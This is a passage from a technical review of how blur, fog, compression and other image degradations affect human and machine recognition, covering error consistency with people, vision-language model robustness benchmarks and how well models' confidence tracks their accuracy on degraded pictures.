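Xu and colleagues tried to provide both, using the human answers from the 2021 tests. They first had to deal with severity settings that can't be compared across degradations. Blur and high-pass filtering are both set by a width in pixels, but larger widths make blurred images harder and high-pass filtered images easier. Contrast is set by the percentage that remains. Hendrycks and Dietterich had divided by AlexNet's errors, but Xu and colleagues object that this only replaces one arbitrary scale with another, based on the peculiarities of a single network.

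They instead measured each setting by how much it harmed people's recognition. They converted every accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), because accuracies on clear pictures are crowded just below 100% and can't go above it. A setting's score is then

(average log-odds on degraded pictures − average log-odds on clear pictures) / s,

where s is the spread of the log-odds on clear pictures. Because s comes only from clear pictures, a setting on which people's results vary widely doesn't look milder than it is.

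On clear pictures the average was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the spread was 0.28. A setting would get −2.7 if everyone scored 80%, −7.6 if everyone scored 50%, and about −17 if everyone guessed among the 16 categories. On this scale, blur with σ = 5 pixels, high-pass filtering with σ = 1 and one strength of eidolon distortion are about equally hard, though they look very different.

Xu and colleagues then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the settings, and four curves were the best choice by two standard criteria. They call the resulting levels reference (clear or nearly clear), near, far and extreme. The extreme level contains the settings where people were only guessing, such as blur with σ = 40. The researchers left this level out of the comparison with models because any agreement between guesses would be due to chance.

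The scale seems more dependable than the four levels. Different settings in the original experiments might have produced different groups, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the far level is loosely defined, probably because few settings fall in it. Each setting also has answers from only four people.

The mistakes people made nevertheless depended more on difficulty than on the kind of degradation. Xu and colleagues compared which categories people confused with each other, and found that the patterns were more alike for two settings of similar difficulty than for two strengths of the same degradation. At the near level, people tended to fail on the same pictures, perhaps because mild damage is enough to spoil pictures that were already ambiguous. At the far level, the pictures they failed on varied more from person to person.

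### Which models stay close to people under blur

Xu and colleagues compared people with 31 models, which they sorted into convolutional networks, vision transformers and image-text models (versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP). They counted EfficientNet as a transformer, although it is a convolutional network. Besides error consistency, they measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer on the pictures they both get wrong. Both measures correct for chance. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a sheep, error consistency is the same whether the model answers "sheep" or "teapot", but misclassification agreement is higher if the model also answers "sheep".

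Under strong blur, where people often did better than the models, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero, while the image-text models' stayed far higher than the other models'. But blur also produced the largest gap between how often two people agreed in their misclassifications and how often a person and a model did. People who misread a blurred picture still tend to give the same wrong answer, and models that misread it are much less likely to give that answer.

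The near-zero score for convolutional networks is probably weak evidence of how they recognise blurred objects, because by that point they hardly recognise any. A network that gives the same answer to most pictures will be right on a more or less random set of them, so its errors can't follow the same pattern as anyone else's. ImageNet networks had behaved like this under strong noise in the Tübingen experiments.

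Across all the degradations, image-text models were the most consistently close to people. Convolutional networks were closer than transformers at the near level, and transformers were closer at the far level, where they did about as well as the image-text models. Transformers did poorly at the near level even though they were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear and nearly clear pictures, so accuracy alone doesn't show how closely a model matches people. Some of that poor result may come from the measure, because a model that is more accurate than people loses error consistency just for that reason.

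Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from language may lead the image-text models towards confusions that make sense to people. Their comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of training data. Nearly all the other models had trained only on ImageNet, while CLIP's far larger collection of web images probably includes many blurred pictures. A fair test would train two models on the same pictures, one with captions and one without.

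No model came close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with one another. Xu and colleagues divided each model's score by the agreement among people under the same conditions, treating that agreement as the ceiling. This makes sense for judging whether a model errs like a person, since we can hardly expect it to match people better than they match each other.

All these results on degraded pictures come from classifiers and CLIP-type models, most of them several years old, and not from the chat models of 2026. The evidence on chat models' errors comes from other tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared error patterns on six tests of reading charts. Every model's errors resembled people's far less than people's errors resembled each other's, though GPT-4V usually came closest. Athreya and Malladi's results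 for silhouettes suggest that newer chat models also err differently from people. Neither result shows how such models fail on blurred photographs, but there is no sign so far that chat models generally make the same errors as people.

### Whether models should make human-like errors

Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a model more predictable and therefore easier to trust. For example, someone who installs a camera over a harbour can see that the boats are hard to make out in a foggy picture and decide not to rely on the model in such weather. This works only if the model has trouble with the same pictures as people. If it also fails on some pictures that look clear, an operator who checks only the difficult-looking ones will miss those errors.

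There is also a good argument for wanting a model's errors to differ from a person's, because a second observer who makes the same mistakes as the first is of little use as a check. In the invented example above, the person and the model are both wrong on 20 pictures in 100 if their errors are as similar as possible, but on only 6 if their errors are unrelated. If someone could always tell which of the two was right, the pair would get 94 pictures right with unrelated errors instead of 80, even though the model is less accurate than the person. Engineers rely on the same effect when they combine the answers of several networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that combining convolutional networks may work less well than hoped, because they fail on so many of the same pictures.

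The 94 is an upper limit, reached only if every disagreement is settled correctly. The person and the model disagree on 38 pictures in 100 if their errors are unrelated, and on 10 if their errors are as similar as possible. If the person always overrules the model, the pair is no more accurate than the person alone. To do better, they need some sign of which of them is more likely to be right, such as a model confidence score that is lower when the model is wrong.

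Human-like errors are also easier to anticipate than to correct. If a model calls a blurred dog a sheep, a human reviewer may well agree, because the picture looks like a sheep to them too. A reviewer who looks at the picture will notice at once if the model calls the dog a teapot.

Whether human-like errors are better therefore depends mostly on whether a person also checks each picture. If someone does, as when a second reader checks a medical scan, a model whose errors differ from people's is more useful. If the model works alone and people only decide in advance when to use it, human-like errors are safer, because people can judge from the conditions roughly where it will fail. Most systems that handle large numbers of pictures are closer to the second case, since their purpose is to save people from looking at each one.

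## Vision-language models on degraded images

The comparisons so far have mostly involved classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. Many people now instead use chat models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary language. A question may require reading a gauge or comparing two bars in a chart, so blur can spoil the answer even when it leaves the objects recognisable. But a chat model also learns about the world from text, so it can sometimes answer correctly even when the picture is useless.

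### How a chat model takes in an image

Software first fits the image to a size that the model accepts. Rehman and Shafique (2026) resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels when they tested the open model InternVL2.5-8B in *BRUCE*. Other models accept images of different sizes. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, cuts a high-resolution image into tiles and uses more tiles for larger images (Erol, 2026, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*).

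An encoder, usually a vision transformer, divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network converts these lists into the same form as the lists that stand for words. The language model processes the converted lists together with the words of the question and writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time.

Shrinking an image before a model processes it can reduce the blur. If a photograph 1,792 pixels wide has Gaussian blur with σ = 4 pixels, shrinking it to 448 pixels wide reduces the blur to σ = 1 pixel, which does little harm. A model that keeps the full resolution receives the image with σ still at 4 pixels. The same photograph could therefore be nearly sharp for one chat model and noticeably blurred for another.

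### Answering without the image

If a chat model can answer many of a test's questions without seeing the pictures, its score will stay high however badly the images are degraded. For example, a question might ask what a man is holding over his head in the rain and offer an umbrella, a ladder, a saxophone and a fish as options.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured how much a model gains from images by asking it the same multiple-choice questions with and without them. They used MMBench, which tests general perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro, which covers university-level subjects from science to art and offers ten options per question. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B got 90.2% of the MMBench questions right with the images and 42.0% without them. On MMMU-Pro it got 35.2% right with the images and 23.8% without, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Some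 of the correct answers without images may come from memory, because both question sets are public and could have been in the training data.

Saxena and colleagues define two measures:

visual gain = accuracy with clear images − accuracy with no images

relative corruption error = drop in accuracy / visual gain.

Qwen3-VL-8B has a visual gain of 48.2 points on MMBench, and the most harmful alteration lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points. The relative corruption error is the share of the gain that was lost, which is 30.2 / 48.2, or 63%. At 100%, the model does no better with the altered images than with none. Hendrycks and Dietterich had used the name "relative corruption error" for a different measure, which compares a network's loss of accuracy with AlexNet's.

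*ChEF* (2023), an earlier set of tests for chat models, subtracted the accuracy of random guessing instead. Corruption barely changed the models' overall accuracy, but it removed much of their accuracy above guessing. Random guessing scores about 28% on MMBench, so this method would attribute about 63 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's score to the images. But the model still gets roughly 14 of those points without the images, from the wording of the questions and answers.

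The relative corruption error becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. The nine main models in VLM-RobustBench gained an average of 46.7 points from the images on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and two of the alterations each lowered its score by 7.4, which gives a relative corruption error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call these "truly adversarial" corruptions. But the published MMMU-Pro percentages fit a sample of 324 questions (the paper describes 532), so the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points amounts to one question.

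In 74% of the settings, the same model was more accurate on altered MMMU-Pro images than on clear ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that it hardly uses the images. That may be right, but the 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, because every altered score is compared with the same clear score. The average gain was only about half a percentage point, so if the clear score happened to be slightly low, nearly every alteration would seem to help.

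### Which alterations do the most harm

VLM-RobustBench alters images in 49 ways. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 of the alterations at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models from four families, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters (learned numbers). Nine models had to reply with only the letter of an option. The other two, both versions of Qwen3-VL, reason at length before answering.

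Most mild alterations lowered accuracy little or not at all. On the 869 MMBench questions, accuracy fell by no more than one point, or rose, in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a mild alteration. At the highest strength, this was true of only 94 combinations, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in 38. Even strong JPEG compression, at quality 20 out of 100, lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 points for the InternVL3.5 models.

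A few alterations did far more damage than their strength would suggest, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe an alteration looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The mildest glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening, which left a tenth of the original brightness, lowered it by only 1.6. The paper's figures for darkening are inconsistent, as one table gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models alone.

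That comparison depends on what they called mild and strong, and Becker and colleagues had already found that severity numbers don't correspond between programs. Darkening also removes less information than it seems to, because an image at a tenth of its original brightness still has about 25 of the 256 levels, which is often enough to show what is in it.

More surprisingly, glass blur did less harm as it got stronger. For the InternVL3.5 models, the loss fell from 9.8 points at the mildest setting to 7.1 at the strongest. In the published list of settings, only the width of the blur changes, rising from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. Glass blur also swaps pixels, and if the amount of swapping stayed the same, the extra blur would smooth away some of the false detail that swapping creates, much as squinting does with a block portrait. Saxena and colleagues did not test this explanation.

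The largest losses came from upsampling, which enlarges the picture, and elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions. At their strongest, they lowered scores by up to 33.9 and 28.8 points respectively. Saxena and colleagues describe current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect the encoder is the cause, because moving or resampling pixels disturbs the contents of its patches, while noise and compression mostly leave everything in place.

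The upsampling result is hard to interpret, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. The strongest setting enlarges by a factor of six, and the paper does not explain how the enlarged picture is fitted into the model's input. If the program crops it to the original size, only one thirty-sixth of the picture is left, and a person would also fail many of the questions. If it keeps the whole picture, the drop in accuracy is much harder to explain.

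Some of the other losses may not be model errors either. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting the colours by 10.1, and mirroring left and right by 6.9. These changes can make the recorded answer wrong when a question asks what is on the left or what colour a car is. A model that describes the altered picture correctly would then be marked as incorrect.

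### Kinds of blur

The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, for the kinds of blur that Saxena and colleagues report by model family.

| Blur | Models | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Glass | InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Motion | InternVL3.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Zoom | Qwen3-VL | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Zoom | InternVL3.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |

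The paper gives no such figures for Gaussian or defocus blur, but neither was ever among the five most harmful alterations for any model on MMBench, which limits how much harm they can have done. At the mild setting, neither can have lowered any of the nine models' scores by more than 2.8 points. At the strong setting, the limit is 5.7 points for Qwen3-VL-30B and 12.7 for two of the InternVL3.5 models. On MMMU-Pro, mild Gaussian blur raised average accuracy by less than half a point, probably by chance.

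Zoom blur may have done more harm because it was stronger. At the strong setting the zoom is 10%, so in a picture 500 pixels wide it smears a point near the left or right edge over about 25 pixels. The strongest Gaussian blur had a radius of 2.5 pixels. If the radius means σ, as it does in common image software, that blur on a picture 500 pixels wide is equivalent to about σ = 1.1 on one 224 pixels wide, which is much weaker than the σ = 7 at which the students in Tübingen still recognised half the objects.

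VLM-RobustBench therefore shows that good open models cope well with slight Gaussian blur, but it does not test blur as strong as the levels at which people clearly outperformed earlier models. Saxena and colleagues also didn't test people on the questions. Human scores from the older experiments can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, because those participants named objects from 16 categories and could not work out the answer from the wording of a question. A fair comparison would give people and chat models the same questions and blurred pictures, and also measure how many questions each could answer with no picture.

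### Whether reasoning makes up for a poor image

A model that reasons before answering could in principle compensate for a degraded image, as people do when they use the road to identify a smear as a car. Saxena and colleagues tested this by comparing the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL answering directly, the same version told to think step by step before answering, and a separate "Thinking" version that always reasons first. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter models on clear images and averaged over all 133 settings. The averages for direct answers are calculated from the published relative corruption errors.

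| Way of answering | MMBench, clear | MMBench, altered | MMMU-Pro, clear | MMMU-Pro, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 90.2 | 87.7 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| Step by step | 89.6 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 38.9 |
| Thinking version | 91.1 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.2 |

Reasoning greatly improved accuracy on MMMU-Pro, and most of the improvement remained under the average alteration. But altering the images lowered accuracy more for the models that reasoned than for the model that answered directly. This isn't necessarily a weakness of reasoning, because the model that answered directly benefited so little from the images that altering them couldn't lower its accuracy much.

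The result is clearer under the strongest upsampling, the most damaging setting. The Thinking version lost 23.1 points on MMMU-Pro and fell to 26.9%, while the version that answers directly lost only 8.9 points and fell to 26.3%. The Thinking version's lead shrank from almost 15 points to less than one, so reasoning hardly helped once the model could no longer use the image.

### Choosing questions that respond to degradation

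A question is little use for measuring robustness if a model gives the same answer whatever happens to the image. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called BENCH-C that excludes such questions. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests and degraded each picture with 19 corruptions at five severities. They then had three small chat models answer the questions and measured how much each model's answer to a question varied across severities.

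For a question with K options, let π₁ to π_K be the shares of the five severities at which a model chose each option. The variation is

K / (K − 1) × (1 − π₁² − … − π_K²).

With four options, a model that answers "A" at three severities and "B" at two scores 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64, and one that always answers "A" scores 0. Sui and colleagues averaged this score over the corruptions and kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models' answers varied. From these they chose 849, favouring questions with high variation and questions unlike those already chosen.

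This removes questions a model can answer from the wording, but it also removes pictures so easy that corruption never changes the answer and questions the small models always got wrong in the same way. Maps, charts and web pages became more common in the final set, and driving scenes less common. BENCH-C is therefore good for exposing differences between models, but its scores will exaggerate how often degradation changes the answer to an ordinary question.

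Sui and colleagues tested 13 models and found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they are right. The higher accuracy may be due to chance rather than better recognition. If a model rates two answers to a question almost equally, any small change to the picture may change its choice, and some wrong answers will become right by luck. BENCH-C probably contains many such questions, because it was built from questions with unstable answers.

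The same thing happens on a smaller scale in VLM-RobustBench. On MMBench, the average mild alteration turned 1.8% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, although almost 3% of answers had changed between right and wrong. At the highest strength, 6.3% went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, so most of the changes were losses.

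### Clean accuracy as a guide

For ordinary classifiers, accuracy on clear images predicts accuracy under many corruptions quite well. The relationship seems looser for chat models. Erol reports only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness on MMRobustBench, which applies 14 corruptions to seven existing tests.

The nine main models in VLM-RobustBench fit this description. The correlation between their clean accuracy on MMBench and their average loss, calculated from the published table, is about −0.5. More accurate models tended to lose less, but there were many exceptions. InternVL3.5-8B was slightly more accurate than Molmo2-8B on clear images (89.1% against 88.4%) but lost an average of 3.3 points, compared with 2.1 for Molmo2-8B. The sample is small, and the models' clean accuracies range only from 85% to 91%, much narrower than the range in the study by Miller's group.

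How much degraded images lower a model's score often depends more on the model's family than on its size. Strong shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, lowered the scores of Gemma 3 and the InternVL3.5 models by more than 12 points on average, but those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 by less than 6. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the model with 8 billion parameters lost more on average than the one with 4 billion, though the largest model lost the least.

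A small test by Erol also found no difference between model sizes. He blurred 100 pictures on which two models had both been correct, then tested the models again. One had 7 billion parameters, compressed to take up less memory, and the other had half a billion. Each got three pictures wrong. However, the blur was very mild. Its σ was nominally 2 pixels, but the program averaged over only 5 by 5 pixels, which cut off the tails of the bell curve and left an effective σ of about 1.3. Three errors out of 100 are also too few to reveal a modest difference between the models.

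### Closed models

All the models in VLM-RobustBench are open, so anyone can download and run them. Rehman and Shafique tested three closed models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and four open ones. They applied Gaussian blur with σ from 1 to 4 pixels, lower contrast, rotation and cropping to pictures from chemistry and mathematics questions. Averaged over these changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy on one set of chemistry questions fell from 85.1% to 80.3%, Gemini's from 58.0% to 53.5%, and Claude's from 58.5% to 43.6%. The accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell only from 87.2% to 84.2%.

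These figures are poor evidence that closed models are less robust. On a harder set of chemistry questions, Claude got none right even with clear pictures. Rehman and Shafique repeated the test with the same result and argue against an error in their program. But the percentages for this set suggest it had about 46 questions, and a model guessing among four options would be very unlikely to get 46 single-answer questions all wrong. The most likely cause is something in how the answers were requested or read, which could have affected Claude's other scores too. Gemini's percentages on the easier set also don't fit the number of questions the other models answered, so Gemini may have been tested on a different sample.

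LLaVA-NeXT, one of the open models, was exactly as accurate on altered pictures as on clear ones in two of the three question sets. The simplest explanation is that its answers did not depend on the pictures. It would still count as perfectly robust on those sets if robustness were measured only by lost accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, tests closed models more carefully, though only Google's and only on simple diagrams. The 170 drawings show either numbered points joined by lines or a grid of black and white squares. Liu asked each model to write down everything in the drawing, such as which points are joined. A single missing line made the transcription wrong, and guessing would have helped little. The table shows how many drawings Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed exactly.

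| Version of the drawings | Exact transcriptions out of 170 |
|---|---|
| Clear | 167 |
| Clear, same requests sent again | 170 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.5 pixels | 165 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 pixels | 167 |
| Half resolution | 165 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 153 |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 160 |
| Slant, wobble, slight blur, noise and compression together | 160 |

Blur had almost no effect. The drawings were between 381 and 741 pixels along their longer side, so a blur of σ = 3 softens the lines without hiding where they run. The only loss too large to put down to chance was 8.2 points, under JPEG compression at quality 30. Heavier compression, at quality 10, led to a loss of 4.1 points. The difference between the two settings is small enough to be chance, and it would be odd if heavier compression really did less harm.

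Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no clear loss under any of the degradations. The open model Gemma 4 31B started out less accurate, and its exact transcriptions fell from 139 to 125 under the stronger blur. That drop was barely statistically significant after Liu corrected for testing ten degradations, and it was not significant when he counted pairs of related drawings as one.

The 8-point loss is much larger than the loss in VLM-RobustBench, where even heavier JPEG compression lowered scores by well under one point. Differences in both the models and the tasks could explain the gap. A multiple-choice question about a photograph usually depends on a few large features, and the answer options help with the rest, whereas an exact transcription fails if the model misreads one line.

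Liu also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash 392 counting questions about the drawings, such as how many different routes lead from one corner to another. When the model wrote a program to do the counting, compression at quality 30 lowered the number of correct answers from 364 to 309. Most of the programs Liu could check counted correctly but used a misread version of the drawing. When the model reasoned without a program, it got 257 right on clear drawings, 244 when Liu sent the same requests again, and between 238 and 254 on the degraded ones. It was already making so many counting mistakes that the extra reading mistakes had little visible effect on its score.

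## Whether a model can tell that it cannot see

A chat model that misreads a blurred picture does less harm if its output gives some warning. Suppose someone photographs a gas meter out of focus and requests the reading. A model that detects the degradation can describe the photograph as blurred. One that lowers its confidence gives a reading with a stated confidence of 40% instead of 95%. One that abstains gives no reading and perhaps requests a better photograph. A model can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, it might describe the photograph as blurred when someone asks about its quality, but still give a wrong reading with 95% confidence.

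### Noticing the degradation

The easiest way to test whether a model notices blur is to show it a sharp photograph and a slightly blurred copy and ask whether they differ. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, tested 20 chat models this way. They blurred each of 1,008 photographs at 50 levels, with the blur radius rising in equal steps from 1 to 10, and looked for the lowest level at which a model reported a difference. Twelve people who took a similar test first noticed the blur at level 1.24 on average, compared with 1.25 for GPT-4o, 1.27 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model. Several very small models barely noticed even the strongest blur, although many of their replies were garbled or incomplete.

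People and the best models probably came out nearly tied on blur because the scale starts too high. Both usually noticed the weakest blur, so the test can't show which would have noticed an even weaker one. The gap was larger for changes in contrast, which people noticed at level 3.42 and GPT-4o, the best of the models, at level 14.96. The methods also differed, with people watching for flicker and the models comparing two separate images.

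The models also had a hint, because the question named the degradation to look for. In a check on four models, this hint lowered the level at which they detected blur by 38% on average. When someone sends a chat model a single photograph and asks what it shows, the model has neither the hint nor the sharp copy.

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 chat models on degraded photographs without showing them the sharp originals. The models had to identify both the type of degradation and its level, from 1 to 5, by choosing among four options. The 13,500 questions covered 27 types of degradation, each applied at all five levels to 100 photographs. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right and GPT-5.4 got 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions and averaged 60.2%. Their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time, excluding 23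 questions on which all three disagreed. Counting those as wrong would lower the figure to 59.8%.

Gaussian blur was the easiest degradation for the models, which averaged 67.4% on it. The majority answer among people was right on all seven pictures, but observers who are right 67% of the time would get seven in a row about once in 16 attempts, so this is weak evidence that people are better. An observer can also notice the blur and still answer wrongly by misjudging its level. People chose the right type of degradation 83.6% of the time but the right level only 69.9%, and the models also often picked too mild a level.

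The options in DistortBench can also reveal the answer. One wrong option has the right type of distortion and the wrong level, another has the right level and the wrong type, and the third usually has both wrong. If the options are Gaussian blur at level 1, lens blur at level 3, Gaussian blur at level 3 and JPEG compression at level 5, the answer must be Gaussian blur at level 3, because only that option shares its type with one alternative and its level with another. This might explain why Qwen3.5 27B did better at level 1 (64.7%) than at levels 2 and 3 (about 55%), even though Gaussian blur at level 1 has a σ of 0.1 pixels, which leaves an ordinary picture unchanged. Asking the questions without the pictures would show how much of the models' accuracy comes from the options.

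### How researchers score confidence

In the experiments of 2016 to 2018, classifiers mostly became less confident as pictures got worse, with some exceptions under heavy noise and blur. But confidence also has to fall by the right amount. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. If a bin holds n of the N answers, it contributes

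(n / N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|,

and the ECE is the sum over all the bins.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it gets 54 (90%) right. On the other 40, its average confidence is 65% and it gets 20 (50%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, so its confidence is off by nine percentage points on average.

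*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that models' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse under distribution shift. A model whose confidence is well calibrated on clear photographs may therefore be badly calibrated on blurred ones.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help anyone find its errors. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The model that always gives 90% scores 0.5, the same as if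 its confidence were random.

### Stated and internal confidence

A chat model's confidence can be measured in two ways. A user can ask it to write a number from 0 to 100 after its answer, which is its stated confidence. Its internal confidence is the probability it computed for the words it wrote. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, but developers of closed models don't always make them available.

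Ferdous compared the two in the small open models Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model had to name the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. It saw every photograph clear and degraded in six ways, each at three strengths, which gave 3,800 answers across both models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B. Resampling means shrinking a picture and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail much as blur does.

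| Photographs | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest resampling | 92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest low light | 22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, so it barely helped in finding errors. Internal confidence was much better at this. Under the strongest motion blur, for example, it was nearly always lower on the seven wrong answers than on the right ones. The result for clear photographs is much weaker evidence because it depends on a single wrong answer. SmolVLM produced a usable stated confidence in only one of five trial runs, and its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less reliably.

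The strongest low light cut brightness to 15% and added noise, which reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy to about the level of guessing. Its stated confidence fell by about three points and its internal confidence by about six. When a model can make out almost nothing, its right answers are lucky guesses, so no measure could have separated them from the wrong ones much better than internal confidence did, although Ferdous counts its drop in AUROC to 0.62 as a failure too. The more serious problem is that the model's confidence stayed above 80% when it should have dropped to about 25%.

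Ferdous tried to correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with one constant, but this made the model more overconfident in the strongest low light. Ferdous chose the constant using clear photographs, where the model was 99% accurate but only about 90% confident, so the correction raised its confidence in both conditions. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clear photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in the low light.

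### Confidence in thickening fog

Low light was the only degradation in that study strong enough to make the models fail. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, followed models all the way from clear pictures to useless ones, and measured the degradation in metres of visibility. They used a standard formula for fog, in which the share of an object's contrast that survives is

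exp(−3.912 × distance / visibility).

Fauzan and Surya used a neural network to estimate the distances in 1,000 everyday photographs, then added fog at eight levels of visibility, halving from 250 metres to 1.95. Visibility here is the distance at which an object keeps 2% of its contrast. At 13.8 metres, a typical distance in these photographs, an object keeps 42% of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres, and 0.1%, less than one brightness level, when it is 7.8 metres.

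Five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, had to choose the name of the object in a red box from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time on clear pictures and 97% at a visibility of 62.5 metres. Its accuracy then fell to 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 and 25% at 3.9, which is no better than guessing. The other models' accuracy fell similarly.

In four of the five models, confidence did not fall with accuracy. At 1.95 metres, where all five were guessing, these four still had an average internal confidence of 68% to 84% and a stated confidence of 61% to 100%. The fifth model, SmolVLM2-2.2B, had an internal confidence of only 38% at that distance, but its internal confidence was too low in thin fog, at 70% when it was right 86% of the time.

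Fauzan and Surya describe this as confidence lagging behind accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy had fallen halfway to chance at a visibility of 12.4 metres, but its confidence had still not fallen halfway at 1.95 metres. "Lag" may understate the problem, because it implies that confidence would eventually fall. When the researchers gave the same model a plain grey image, its internal confidence was 82% and its stated confidence 90%, almost exactly the same as in the thickest fog.

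In thin fog, a model's internal confidence was still a good guide to whether its answers were right, as it had been under moderate degradation in Ferdous's study. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of internal confidence was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres. But a confidence threshold set on clear pictures can be unreliable on degraded ones. At visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and in simulated water, only 45% of the answers to which this model gave an internal confidence of at least 90% were right. When the researchers told the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its stated confidence in the thickest fog averaged 96%, compared with 90% without that instruction.

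A test with ImageNet-C's fog would have missed the problem. Judged by remaining contrast, its five severities correspond to visibilities of about 110 to 55 metres in these photographs. At those visibilities, the models' accuracy stayed within five points of their accuracy on clear pictures. The figures in metres depend on the network's distance estimates, which Fauzan and Surya could not verify. If those estimates were all wrong by the same factor, every visibility would change by that factor, but the comparison between accuracy and confidence would not be affected.

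It is unclear whether larger models do better. Fauzan and Surya cite a study of the Qwen2-VL family in which larger models' internal confidence was better at detecting errors, but their stated confidence was still a weak indicator. In Fauzan and Surya's own test, the largest of the five models, Qwen3-VL-4B, had the lowest stated confidence in the thickest fog (61%), but its internal confidence was still 84%. The findings are hard to compare because the cited study measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas these percentages are average confidence levels.

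### Weighing a blurred picture against text

An observer with other evidence can also respond to blur by relying less on the picture, as people do when their senses conflict. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) cites a 1983 experiment by Heller in which touch dominated sight once people's vision was blurred. This is evidence that people trust blurred vision less, but it doesn't show that their confidence falls by the right amount.

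Barua and colleagues tested whether four open chat models also shift their reliance between pictures and text. They used 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. For example, the picture might show a blue sky and the passage describe a grey one. They blurred the pictures with σ of up to 32 pixels and replaced some or all of the words in the passages with random ones.

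They then tried to predict each model's choice from the evidence in each source, measured in log-odds:

log-odds of the text's answer = starting preference + b₁ × evidence from the text + b₂ × evidence from the picture.

The starting preference is the model's preference when it has only the question, and the evidence from a source is how far that source alone shifts this preference. If the two sources are independent, an ideal observer would give each a weight of 1.

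In an invented example, an ideal observer starts with no preference between "grey" and "blue". The passage alone would make "grey" nine times as probable as "blue", which is a log-odds of 2.2 for "grey". The photograph alone would make "blue" 20 times as probable as "grey", which is a log-odds of −3.0. The two add up to −0.8, so the observer gives "grey" a probability of 31%. If blur weakens the photograph's evidence to −1.0, the sum becomes 1.2 and the probability of "grey" rises to 77%.

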